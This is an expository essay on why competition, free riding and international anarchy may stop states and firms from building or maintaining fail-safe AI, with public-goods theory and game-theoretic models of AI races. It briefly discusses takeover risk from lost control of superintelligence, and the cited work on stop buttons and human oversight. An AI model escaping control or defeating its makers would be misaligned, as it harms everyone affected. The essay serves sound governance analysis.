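# Why states and firms may fail to build and maintain fail-safe AI: competition, short-term incentives and international anarchy

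## The argument and its premises

Fail-safe artificial intelligence (AI) is designed to fall into a harmless state when some part of it fails. Much AI safety research concerns whether engineers could build such a system. Some political scientists, lawyers and philosophers argue that even if fail-safe AI is technically possible, states and firms may fail to build or maintain it because of how they make decisions. Safety work takes time and money. Rivals may use that time to get ahead, no world government can hold them to a promise to wait, and the people in charge will often have left office before any neglect shows.

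Everyone involved can understand the danger and prefer a world in which all AI is safe, yet still contribute to this failure. The argument is about what is likely. Its proponents don't claim to have proved that safe AI can't be achieved, and several propose remedies.

### What "fail-safe" means

The term "fail-safe" comes from engineering, and train brakes are an example. In the simplest kind of air brake, a compressor pushes air down a pipe to each car, and the air presses the brakes on. If the pipe leaks, the driver has no brakes. In George Westinghouse's automatic brake of 1872, each car instead carries its own tank of compressed air, and pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off. When that pressure drops, for whatever reason, each car uses the air in its tank to apply the brakes, even if nobody has noticed a fault. According to *#273 Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake*, a notice from the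 American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the entire train halts if air escapes or if cars separate.

Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017), an entry in the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, describes a fail-safe thing as "able to enter or remain in a safe state" when a failure occurs. An older entry, Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), notes that engineers should define the safe conditions for the particular application. A stopped train is more or less safe, but an aeroplane whose engines stop in mid-air is not, which is why airliners have more than one engine. The note matters a good deal for AI because a system that answers customers' questions can safely stop, while one that balances a power grid can do so only if something else takes over.

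Applied to AI, the term means that people can stop the system without the stop itself doing harm, that someone monitors it well enough to know when to stop it, and that its developer holds it back when it fails its safety tests. The EU's AI Act already formally requires the first two for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable human overseers to monitor such a system and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".

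Someone has to decide to withhold a model that has failed its tests, and the people who must make that decision are often the ones who lose money by it. This makes withholding a model less like Westinghouse's brake, which acts without anyone's decision.

### Anarchy, externalities and equilibrium

In international relations, anarchy means that no authority above states can make them keep their agreements. It does not necessarily mean disorder. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is built on this idea. Citizens can call on courts and police, but states cannot, so each has to look after its own security. Waltz called this self-help and thought it pushed very different states toward similar behaviour. Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977) starts from the same fact but stresses that states without a common government still share rules and institutions, such as diplomacy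 and international law, and keep a fair amount of order. Alexander Wendt went further in 1992, arguing that anarchy by itself determines nothing and that its effects depend on how states have come to see one another.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the one who acts. A developer that skips a month of testing saves that month, but if the system does damage, most of it may fall on strangers. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, warn of companies that keep the gains from a product and push its costs onto society. One of their examples is the tobacco industry, which learned from its own research that cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them for decades.

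In a collective action problem, parties acting in their own interests produce a result that they all like less than another they could have had. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), which summarizes a review de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum, distinguishes coordination problems, such as developing a common AI platform, from competitive situations such as AI races. Coordination problems are easier because what is good for each party is mostly good for the group. The argument about fail-safe AI concerns races, where individual and group interests diverge.

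The last term is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two firms can each spend either three or six months on safety testing, and both plan on six. One drops to three and moves ahead, and the other matches it. They are level again, but each does less testing than it wanted, and neither can return to six months alone without falling behind. Grey and Segerie describe the same process more generally, with every company investing less in safety than it would like while their relative positions stay about the same. The three-month outcome is an equilibrium, so it is stable, but it is not necessarily good. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game with this structure, though people dispute whether AI rivals are really playing it.

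### The six premises

Different writers put the argument differently. Laid out step by step, it goes like this:

1. Safety costs its provider something. Testing, monitoring and waiting use up time, money or performance, a price often called the safety tax.
2. Much of the benefit of safety goes to others. A developer that prevents a disaster does a favour to everyone who would have suffered from it, including rivals who paid nothing.
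3. No authority can enforce agreements between states.
4. Rivals cannot easily check or trust each other. A state that keeps its promise to slow down may find out too late that another state has broken the same promise.
5. Leaders discount the future, meaning that they count later gains and losses for less than present ones.
6. Everyone who matters must keep safety up, and must do so indefinitely. One lapse by one capable developer may be enough for a disaster.

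Therefore states and firms may never build reliable fail-safe AI, or may build it and then fail to maintain it.

Most of these premises are matters of degree. Safety might cost a developer 1 percent of its budget or half of it, and the conclusion is stronger if the cost is higher.

The third premise covers only states, but firms built most of today's leading AI systems, and governments can fine firms or shut them down. To apply to firms, the argument needs a further premise that governments hold back from using that power because strict rules at home might give a rival abroad the lead. Without that premise, a competent regulator could end a race between two firms in the same country.

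The two halves of the conclusion also rest on different premises. "Not built" depends largely on the first two. If safety cost nothing, or if whoever paid for it received the whole benefit, developers would have far less reason to skimp. The third and fourth premises explain why rivals who see the problem can't solve it simply by making an agreement. The fifth makes the problem worse but isn't strictly necessary, since a leader who cares deeply about the next century might still cut corners if she thought a more reckless rival was about to win. But an impatient leader could neglect safety even without a rival, because the costs come now and the benefits come later.

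The "not maintained" part of the conclusion depends on the fifth and sixth premises and on a continuing form of the first, that upkeep costs something every year. It doesn't require anarchy, because the officials of a single world government with fail-safe AI and no competitors could still let the monitoring budget shrink after thirty years without an incident. Where several states have advanced AI, the third and fourth premises also apply, because each state has to keep paying for upkeep while doubting that the others are.

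A simple calculation shows how demanding the sixth premise is. Suppose that five developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of letting their safeguards lapse, independently of one another. The chance that none of them lets its safeguards lapse is 0.99^5, or about 95 percent, over one year and 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, over twenty years. A yearly risk that looks negligible for one developer therefore makes at least one lapse more likely than not across the group over two decades. These figures are invented, and a lapse that somebody notices and repairs need not hurt anyone.

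### Who has made the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential early version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described a race dynamic in which projects that fear being overtaken shift effort from safety to speed.

Two years later, the research group AI Impacts (2016) put the matter in economic terms. It classed "friendly AI", meaning safe superintelligence that works for everyone's benefit, as a global public good. Private companies tend to supply too little of such goods. A government can step in within its own country, but nobody can do so between countries, and the group thought a world government was unlikely to arrive before superintelligence. It expected each country to see another's project as a serious threat to its security, and it feared a race in which countries put speed before safety. The post assumes that governments lead the work, which they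 did not in 2016 and do not now.

AI Impacts thought that, without a race, governments would probably make a substantial attempt to solve the technical problems of control, much as one country might pay for defence against asteroids because it wants the protection for itself. So in this version of the argument, rivalry causes most of the harm, and the problem described in the second premise does limited harm on its own.

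The political scientist Allan Dafoe brought the concern into academic research with *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), which treats racing, and the safety precautions that racers may skip, as a central source of danger.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman approaches the problem through regulation. In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published in Just Security when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, he observes that companies and governments have produced many principles for responsible AI since about 2016. Yet companies are releasing more powerful systems ever more quickly, and shrinking or sidelining their safety teams to do it. Chesterman blames three obstacles for this contradiction.

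The first premise is that power has moved from public to private hands. In 2014, academic institutions released most machine learning models. In 2022, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. The US government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and Google spent the same amount on its AI laboratory DeepMind alone.

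Chesterman's second obstacle is that most states worry more about regulating too much than too little, because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. He adds that timing makes regulation harder, citing David Collingridge's dilemma that a technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows its harms, but slow and costly to control by the time the harms are plain.

The third premise is that international institutions handle collective action problems badly, and climate change is the usual example. The "tragedy" of the title is that the parties best placed to regulate AI care least about doing it, while those who care most have little power.

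Chesterman's second obstacle connects international anarchy to the behaviour of firms, a step the argument was missing. His first adds a point that the six premises leave out. Private companies are in a position to slow or stop AI, but international organisations are either poorly designed to include them or opposed outright to doing so.

A later EU decision looks like an example of the second obstacle. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the stop button. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Other parts of the law are already in force, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) points to the language surrounding the delay, including "burden reduction"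 and "protecting Europe's competitiveness", which is what Chesterman would predict. But Danish Standards also reports a more practical motive, which was to let companies have the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties began. Raposo herself thinks the Act demands too much, and complains that the EU postponed the requirements without fixing the Act. Fear of losing out to other countries was probably part of the reason for the delay, but the case doesn't show how large a part.

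Competitive pressure is easier to see at the global level. Chatham House, a London think tank, judges that competition between the United States and China has stalled discussions of global AI governance. Opponents of a slowdown or moratorium often argue that losing the race would itself be an existential risk.

### Two replies

De Neufville lists three ways to deal with collective action problems: government regulation, private markets, and self-organisation by the parties. He thinks none is enough for every case and suggests a mix. There is no government over states to regulate them, and the two main replies to the argument roughly depend on markets and self-organisation working instead.

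One reply is that restraint can serve self-interest. A state has reason to avoid causing an AI disaster even if nobody forces it to, because the disaster would harm it too. AI Impacts makes part of this case in its post on the problem. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when a nuclear power was fighting a country that had none and would have gained a military advantage. Following the economist Scott Barrett, the post attributes this to a taboo. A state that broke it would lose its reputation and might, in the extreme, bring on a nuclear war. AI Impacts suggests that a similar taboo might develop around superintelligence if every power able to build it understood the possible effects equally well. People who make this reply can accept the third premise in full, but they deny that rivals always need an enforcer. They also think the second premise is overstated, since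 whoever provides safety gets a good share of the benefit.

The other reply is that firms may have commercial reasons to make AI safe, since customers may prefer AI they can trust and may leave a firm whose product causes a scandal. Grey and Segerie compare AI with the drug industry, where companies compete intensely and hurry to reach the market but rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators reject medicines that lack extensive testing, injured patients can sue, and doctors and patients strongly prefer treatments with a proven record. If AI worked like this, the safety tax would shrink and a firm that made its AI safe would get more of the benefit, which would weaken both of the first two premises. However, two of these three pressures come from the state, through regulators and courts, so the comparison is with a regulated market. Grey and Segerie wrote in 2025 that AI still lacked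 most of these pressures, partly because customers struggle to tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

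## Who pays for safety and who benefits

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A low risk of world war is one example, and a low risk of an AI disaster is another. A country that spends nothing on preventing an AI disaster is as safe from it as a country that pays for prevention. This tempts countries to free ride, or enjoy the good while others pay for it. How much this supports the argument about fail-safe AI depends on who would lose from a disaster and whether one party could prevent it alone.

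### Olson's logic

The economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people with a common interest won't necessarily act on it, even when they are all rational and agree about what to do, because each would rather the others contributed. Social scientists had previously assumed that such people would act.

According to Olson, a member of a group gains by paying for a shared good alone if its own share of the benefit is greater than the whole cost. Suppose that a safety measure costs $10 billion and would prevent $200 billion of expected harm. The measure is worth twenty times its price, but a country that would suffer 2 percent of the harm avoids only $4 billion of harm by buying it. A country that would suffer 25 percent avoids $50 billion, so it should buy the measure even if nobody else contributes.

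Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from the good to pay for all of it alone. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether a given member contributes, so its members will pay only if they are coerced or offered a separate reward that non-payers don't get. In an intermediate group, no member would pay for everything, but the others would notice if one stopped paying. Olson thought such a group might or might not provide the good. Larger groups do worse because each member's share of the benefit is smaller and organising everyone costs more. But only a handful of firms build frontier AI, most of them in the United States or China, so Olson's bleakest result, which is about large groups, doesn't apply to them.

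Even a privileged group usually gets too little of the good. The country that would suffer a quarter of the harm will fund any measure that prevents more than four dollars of harm per dollar spent, but it will turn down one that prevents three, even though the world would gain. Smaller countries benefit from what the large one has bought, so they have little reason to add to it. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it could help explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of NATO.

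*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes the overuse of a shared resource. A herdsman who adds a cow to a shared pasture gets nearly all of the proceeds but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Every herdsman reasons this way, so the pasture is ruined. People often describe the problem of who pays for AI safety as a tragedy of the commons too, but a published safety method, unlike grass, doesn't run out however many developers use it.

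Hardin's remarks on pollution apply more closely to AI. A factory discharges its waste because cleaning up would cost it more than its own share of the damage. The damage to others is an externality, as is the risk they bear from a developer's unsafe system. A government or a donor can pay for a safety method that nobody has supplied, but if developers are imposing risks on everyone, someone has to restrain them. Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and fines, which is hard to arrange between states under anarchy.

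### How contributions combine

In the standard theory, the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it may instead be the smallest contribution or the largest. Barrett applied similar categories to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), and added "mutual restraint" for goods that consist in states not doing something. (He also has a category for common standards, such as the measurement of time, which cause less trouble because nobody needs to enforce them.) The parts of AI safety can be sorted roughly like this:

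| Type of good | What the level depends on | Example outside AI | Part of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best single attempt | Deflecting an asteroid | A published alignment method, meaning a way to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of all efforts | Slowing climate change | The world's stock of safety research and test results |
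| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Eradicating polio | Guarding dangerous models against theft |
| Mutual restraint | Everyone holding back | Not using nuclear weapons | Not releasing a dangerous system |

AI Impacts also classed solving the technical problems of alignment as a single best effort. It applied the category of mutual restraint to a different danger, that a country with superintelligence would keep the benefits for itself.

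Barrett and Hirshleifer can both be right about single best efforts, because they ask different questions. Barrett asks whether anyone will supply the good, and is fairly optimistic because one country often gains enough to pay for all of it. Hirshleifer compares how much is supplied with what would be best for the group, and found that groups undersupply these goods worst of all. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, gives satellite navigation as an example of a system that one country has reason to build for itself. He adds that leaders would still rather have some other capable country pay, so the world tends to get too little of such things.

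Hirshleifer found that groups undersupply weakest-link goods only mildly, because a party that neglects its own link lowers the level for itself too. He thought this explained why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing his duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed the pattern, with the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot ones. It also notes that people generally free ride far less than the traditional theory predicts, which is some evidence against the more pessimistic versions of the argument.

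When a system is only as reliable as its weakest link, everyone depends on the least willing participant. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models teams whose combined work keeps a computer system running. In the weakest-link case, each party matches the others' effort up to the level it would choose for itself, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all. If the parties are identical, the best equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, whatever its size. If their costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include a party that finds safety expensive, so the system becomes less reliable as the group grows.

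Mutual restraint is harder still. A party that neglects a weakest-link good, such as polio eradication, saves some money but loses some safety, and it gains no advantage over others. A developer that releases a powerful system while its rivals hold back may also win their customers or give its country a military lead. Barrett's scheme reflects part of this, since mutual restraint involves no costs to share but agreements on it are hard to enforce.

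One laboratory can invent an alignment method for the whole world. But if the method makes models slower or more expensive, each developer will decide separately whether to use it. The world's safety will then still depend on developers who had no part in inventing it.

### The risk from several developers

Suppose ten developers can each build a system capable of causing a disaster, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of causing one over a fixed period. These figures are invented. The chance that all ten avoid a disaster is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent, so the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 18 percent.

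Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2 percent risk of a failure, so that the total risk of at least one failure is 18.3 percent. If one developer halves its risk to 1 percent, the total falls to 17.5 percent. If all ten do, it falls to 9.6 percent. A developer that pays for this improvement alone therefore reduces the total risk by less than one percentage point, and shares the benefit with everyone else. It may well refuse to pay, although all ten might be glad to if the others did too.

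The worst developer matters most, but this isn't strictly a weakest-link good, because improving the other developers also reduces the total risk. Suppose nine developers each have a 1 percent risk and the tenth has an 11 percent risk. The total is then 18.7 percent, close to what it was before. Halving the careless developer's risk lowers the total by 5 percentage points, to 13.7 percent, while halving one careful developer's risk lowers it by only 0.4 points.

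The assumption that different developers' systems fail independently is doubtful. Developers use similar methods and hire from one another, so a flaw that one has missed may have escaped the others too. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, notes that agents built partly from the same components may share vulnerabilities. Among papers bridging the two fields, it found only six on whether individually safe systems are safe together.

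If half of each developer's 2 percent risk came from a flaw common to all ten, the chance of at least one disaster would drop to between 10 and 11 percent. But the shared flaw would affect all ten systems at once, possibly leaving no sound system to fall back on. Anyone who found the flaw and published a cheap remedy could lower the risk for everyone.

The calculation also assumes that each developer's risk doesn't depend on what the others do. If competition led all ten to cut corners and doubled each one's risk to 4 percent, the total would be about 34 percent. The total could also fall if a minor accident at one firm frightened the rest into being more careful.

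### Two ways to classify the problem

De Neufville and Baum first use actors' interests to distinguish coordination problems from races. They then ask whether anyone can restrict access to the good, whether use depletes it, and how many actors must contribute. Interests are easiest to reconcile when a supplier can charge for access and the supply doesn't run out. A firm can charge customers for a more reliable model, but it can't charge everyone who benefits from a lower risk of disaster.

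De Neufville and Baum also stress that AI races aren't necessarily dangerous and might bring useful AI sooner. A race becomes dangerous when each actor's interest in speed diverges from the common interest in safety. On their account, the same safety measure may be easy or hard to get, depending on how the actors compete.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper led by researchers in Oxford, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues treat safety as a public good but point out that many of the means of producing it are not public. Computing power and skilled staff are limited, and a state can keep a testing tool secret. They sort safety work into aggregate effort, weakest link and single best shot, with no category for mutual restraint. Withholding a dangerous system fits best under weakest link, which they compare to disease control. They recognise that states may hold back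 from safety work because they fear competitors will spend the same resources on offensive AI. But they treat this as an obstacle to supplying safety, whereas de Neufville and Baum classify problems mainly by whether interests diverge. The Oxford scheme is more useful than theirs for deciding how to fund research, but less useful for the decision not to release a model, because it leaves out what a developer gains by releasing it.

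Some safety work also makes AI more capable, a problem that Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". For example, better interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) might help people both oversee a system and build a riskier one. A state may therefore refuse to share such work with a rival, even though sharing would make everyone safer. Fail-safe design partly avoids this problem because, according to the paper, developers can clearly separate shutdown mechanisms and testing protocols from capability research.

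The paper also warns that calling safety a global public good may let the leading developers avoid responsibility, because it makes safety everyone's duty without assigning it to anyone in particular. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* makes this criticism of an open letter whose signatories include executives and co-founders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The letter calls for guardrails but doesn't specify who should pay for them.

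### Would a leader pay anyway?

By Olson's reasoning, a leading state that would suffer much of the harm from an AI disaster should be willing to pay for safety without waiting for others. This objection to the claim that states will underinvest in safety mostly succeeds when one actor's best effort is enough to protect everyone.

A large state can afford a research programme that would protect it even if every other country used the results for free. Blomquist and colleagues accept that great powers may act as a privileged group in this way. Such a state would probably still spend less than would be best for the world.

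The objection is also stronger when there are few developers. If two developers each have a 2 percent risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4 percent, and either developer can halve it by eliminating its own risk. With ten such developers, eliminating one developer's risk only lowers the total from 18.3 to 16.6 percent.

Firms have less reason than states to pay for safety. A firm can't lose more than it is worth, so other people bear the rest of the damage from a large disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how one careless AI developer could devastate the whole industry while its competitors bore most of the losses. It predicts that self-interested firms will take much less care than they should. Firms have commercial reasons to invest in safety, but only to prevent harm they would bear themselves. The paper suggests that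 a government mandate, a form of coercion in Olson's terms, might even raise the industry's profits by preventing an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of public trust that would follow.

The objection is weakest when safety depends on mutual restraint. A leading developer can pay for a safety method by itself, but however much it values safety, it has to persuade, pay or force the other developers to hold back too.

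Paying developers to withhold a dangerous system may be difficult. Olson noticed that firms trying to keep a price high usually need every competitor to take part, so any of them can hold out for a larger share of the gains. Developers would be in much the same position, and the last one to join the agreement could demand a large payment.

Setting an example may sometimes help. In Varian's weakest-link model, parties that act in turn reach the highest level of safety that the least willing party would accept, because the first to act knows that the other will match it. When safety depends on the parties' total effort, the first to act may do nothing and leave the work to the other. Neither version includes the prize a developer might win by going ahead while others wait.

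That prize can even make a leader who cares about safety move faster, if it thinks its rivals are more careless. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting alone may set off more racing, which could undo some of the good they do. They suggest that technologically advanced countries outside any rivalry could take the lead on safety instead, but the states with the most advanced AI are competing with one another. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, papers on racing largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions. They disagree mainly about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

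## Which game rivals are playing

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. If so, a rival's promise to pause is unreliable unless someone can punish cheating. But the rivals might be playing a different game, and in some games restraint is much easier. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) lists payoff structure, meaning how each side ranks the possible outcomes, as one of three conditions that help explain why states sometimes cooperate under anarchy.

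### Four games

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or pause. Each table below gives one state's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking determines which game the states are playing. In each column, the higher number marks the state's best response to that choice by its rival.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays more in both columns:

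| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

Both states therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Reassuring each state that its rival will pause doesn't help, because it would still race. To get both to pause, someone has to change the payoffs, for example by imposing a penalty of more than 2 on racing, or the states have to deal with each other often enough that each can punish cheating later.

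Swapping the 5 and the 3 turns the game into a stag hunt, also called a trust game or trust dilemma. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare alone.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 5 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Pausing together is now the best outcome, and neither state gains by abandoning it. But racing together is also an equilibrium, because neither state wants to pause alone, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. The remedy is assurance, such as inspections that show whether the rival is pausing.

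Swapping the 1 and the 0 in the prisoner's dilemma gives chicken, the game of two drivers who speed toward each other, each hoping that the other will swerve:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 5 | 0 |

In a game of Chicken, a state does best by doing the opposite of what its rival does. The expected outcome is that one races and the other gives way, but each wants to be the one that races, and both do worst if neither gives way. They need a means of deciding who gives way, perhaps with compensation, and a chance to back down before it is too late.

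Making both swaps gives harmony:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 5 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 0 |

In a game without conflict, pausing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does, so both pause without a treaty. At most they need information, in case one of them has misjudged its own payoffs. Bruns (2018) describes how changes in how players rank the outcomes can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and then into a game without conflict.

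Rivals may also be in deadlock, where both sides would rather race together than pause together. Oye describes this as an absence of mutual interest, and an agreement can't help rivals who don't want one. Each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this structure, because two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Over the whole game, before counting risk, each player earns 68 if both are always unsafe and 59 if both are always safe. Always playing unsafe is therefore worse for the pair only if it carries more than about a 13 percent chance of losing everything.

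*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These pairings are a reasonable first guess, but a capability race can become any of the three games as the risk of disaster changes.

### A worked example

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 5 if it races alone, 3 if both pause, 1 if both race and 0 if it pauses alone. In this example, a disaster would also lower each state's payoff by C, whoever causes it. The chance of disaster is zero if both pause, 10 percent if one races and 12 percent if both do. If the two projects' risks were independent, the chance with both racing would be 19 percent, so 12 percent implies that the projects mostly share the same flaws.

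If the rival pauses, a state that races gains 2 but takes on an expected loss of 0.10C, so racing is worth it only if C is below 20. If the rival is already racing, a state that joins in gains 1 and raises the risk by only two percentage points, an expected loss of 0.02C, so joining in is worth it only if C is below 50. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 20 and a stag hunt when C is between 20 and 50. When C is above 50, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

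If the second racer instead doubles the risk to 20 percent, joining a race adds an expected loss of 0.10C, so it is worthwhile only when C is below 10. Racing against a rival that pauses is still worthwhile when C is below 20. When C is between 10 and 20, each state wants to race if the other pauses and pause if the other races, which makes this a game of chicken. When C is above 20, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

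| Cost of disaster (C) | Risk if both race | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 3 | 4 | −0.2 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 12% | 3 | 2 | −2.6 | −3 | Stag hunt |
| 60 | 12% | 3 | −1 | −6.2 | −6 | Harmony |
| 15 | 20% | 3 | 3.5 | −2 | −1.5 | Chicken |

The game depends on how bad the disaster would be compared with what a state gains by racing, and on how much risk a second racer adds. A state can reason that the danger is there anyway and that it may as well get the benefits, but only if the second racer adds little to that danger.

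In the stag hunt range, a state still has to guess what its rival will do. When C is 30, it should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 29 percent likely to pause, but when C is 21, that threshold rises to 85 percent. Two states in a stag hunt could therefore still race if the disaster is only just bad enough to make pausing worthwhile.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, reaches a similar result for AI systems that design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. A player who starts this process gains 1 but causes expected damage r to both players. If the damage from two such processes adds up, then at r = 1/4 both players are better off when both go ahead, at r = 3/4 they face a prisoner's dilemma, and at r = 3/2 neither should go ahead whatever the other does. If a second process adds no damage, r = 3/2 gives a stag hunt instead. Conitzer thinks the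 truth probably lies between these two assumptions about damage.

Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well do so too, since this won't change whether the house burns down. Yet it would be odd for them to start. His best explanation is habit: the neighbours used to light tiny candles, which did no harm, and each still expects the other to light candles now that only big ones are on sale. On this view, AI developers may keep racing because they expect one another to carry on as before.

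### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries developing AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is sure to succeed, even if both choose the baseline pace. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of c.

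A country that accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline pace raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, where x is the slower country's chance. If A and B are the values of coming first and second, this gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds c, the expected loss from accelerating, and a stag hunt if c is larger. Suppose coming first is worth 100 more than coming second and the slower country has a 20 percent chance of coming first. Accelerating is then worth 30, so an expected loss of 20 gives a prisoner's dilemma and an expected loss of 40 gives a stag hunt.

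The report's title describes only one of these two results. A race also remains an equilibrium in this model however large c is, because one accelerating country is enough to impose all of c. This matches the case in the worked example where a second racer adds no risk. Abraham and colleagues recognise that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It starts from two assumptions that advocates of racing share, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and understand this. Given these assumptions, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack to stop it. An AI able to defeat the world's great powers would also endanger its makers if they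 lost control of it, and even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own political system. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather not build superintelligence, as long as the other doesn't.

This is a good argument against the view that a decisive prize makes racing obviously rational. But the suggestion that any non-negligible chance of these disasters is enough goes too far. A 10 percent chance turns the worked example into a stag hunt only if the loss from the disaster is at least ten times what a state gains by racing alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives similar thresholds. The game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad.

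Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state races anyway. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, ending in either lost control or Chinese dominance. If American leaders consider both outcomes equally bad, they will race. In a stag hunt, a state that doesn't trust its rival enough can be expected to do this.

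Katzke and Futerman illustrate their game with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. On those figures, a state should hold back if there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance could be far from perfect. However, their figures make restraint alone only slightly worse than a joint race. Suppose pausing alone in the worked example paid −20 instead of 0, before counting the disaster. At C = 30, a state would then need to be 95 percent confident that its rival would pause, up from 29 percent. The game would still be a stag hunt, but a very fragile one. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race might end just as badly as being left behind, which would lower the required confidence again.

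In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the payoffs in the stag hunt table above. They put joint restraint at 5 rather than 3 because they think cooperation would reduce several risks at once, possibly including the risk of war. Their numbers are illustrative, but swapping the top two payoffs would turn the table into a prisoner's dilemma, so the disagreement over which game rivals are playing can be narrow. They also distinguish verification, which lets a state see what its rival is doing, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs. Verification may be enough in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also needs enforcement.

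Papers that find a prisoner's dilemma sometimes do so because they leave disaster out of the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. More dangerous AI doesn't reduce security under this formula, so each state cuts safety to the minimum. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. When he adds cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, he finds that conditions for cooperation could appear.

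### Four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when it would be in two states' own interest to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap is the leading state's advantage in such things as computing power, research and national income.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
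- The cost of lost control is the harm from an uncontrolled system, measured against a safe win, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty reflects how little anyone knows about whether and how superintelligence can be built. The more of it there is, the less a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chances.

Each state either races or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A pausing state can still win, at a safer pace, and has no chance of causing one.

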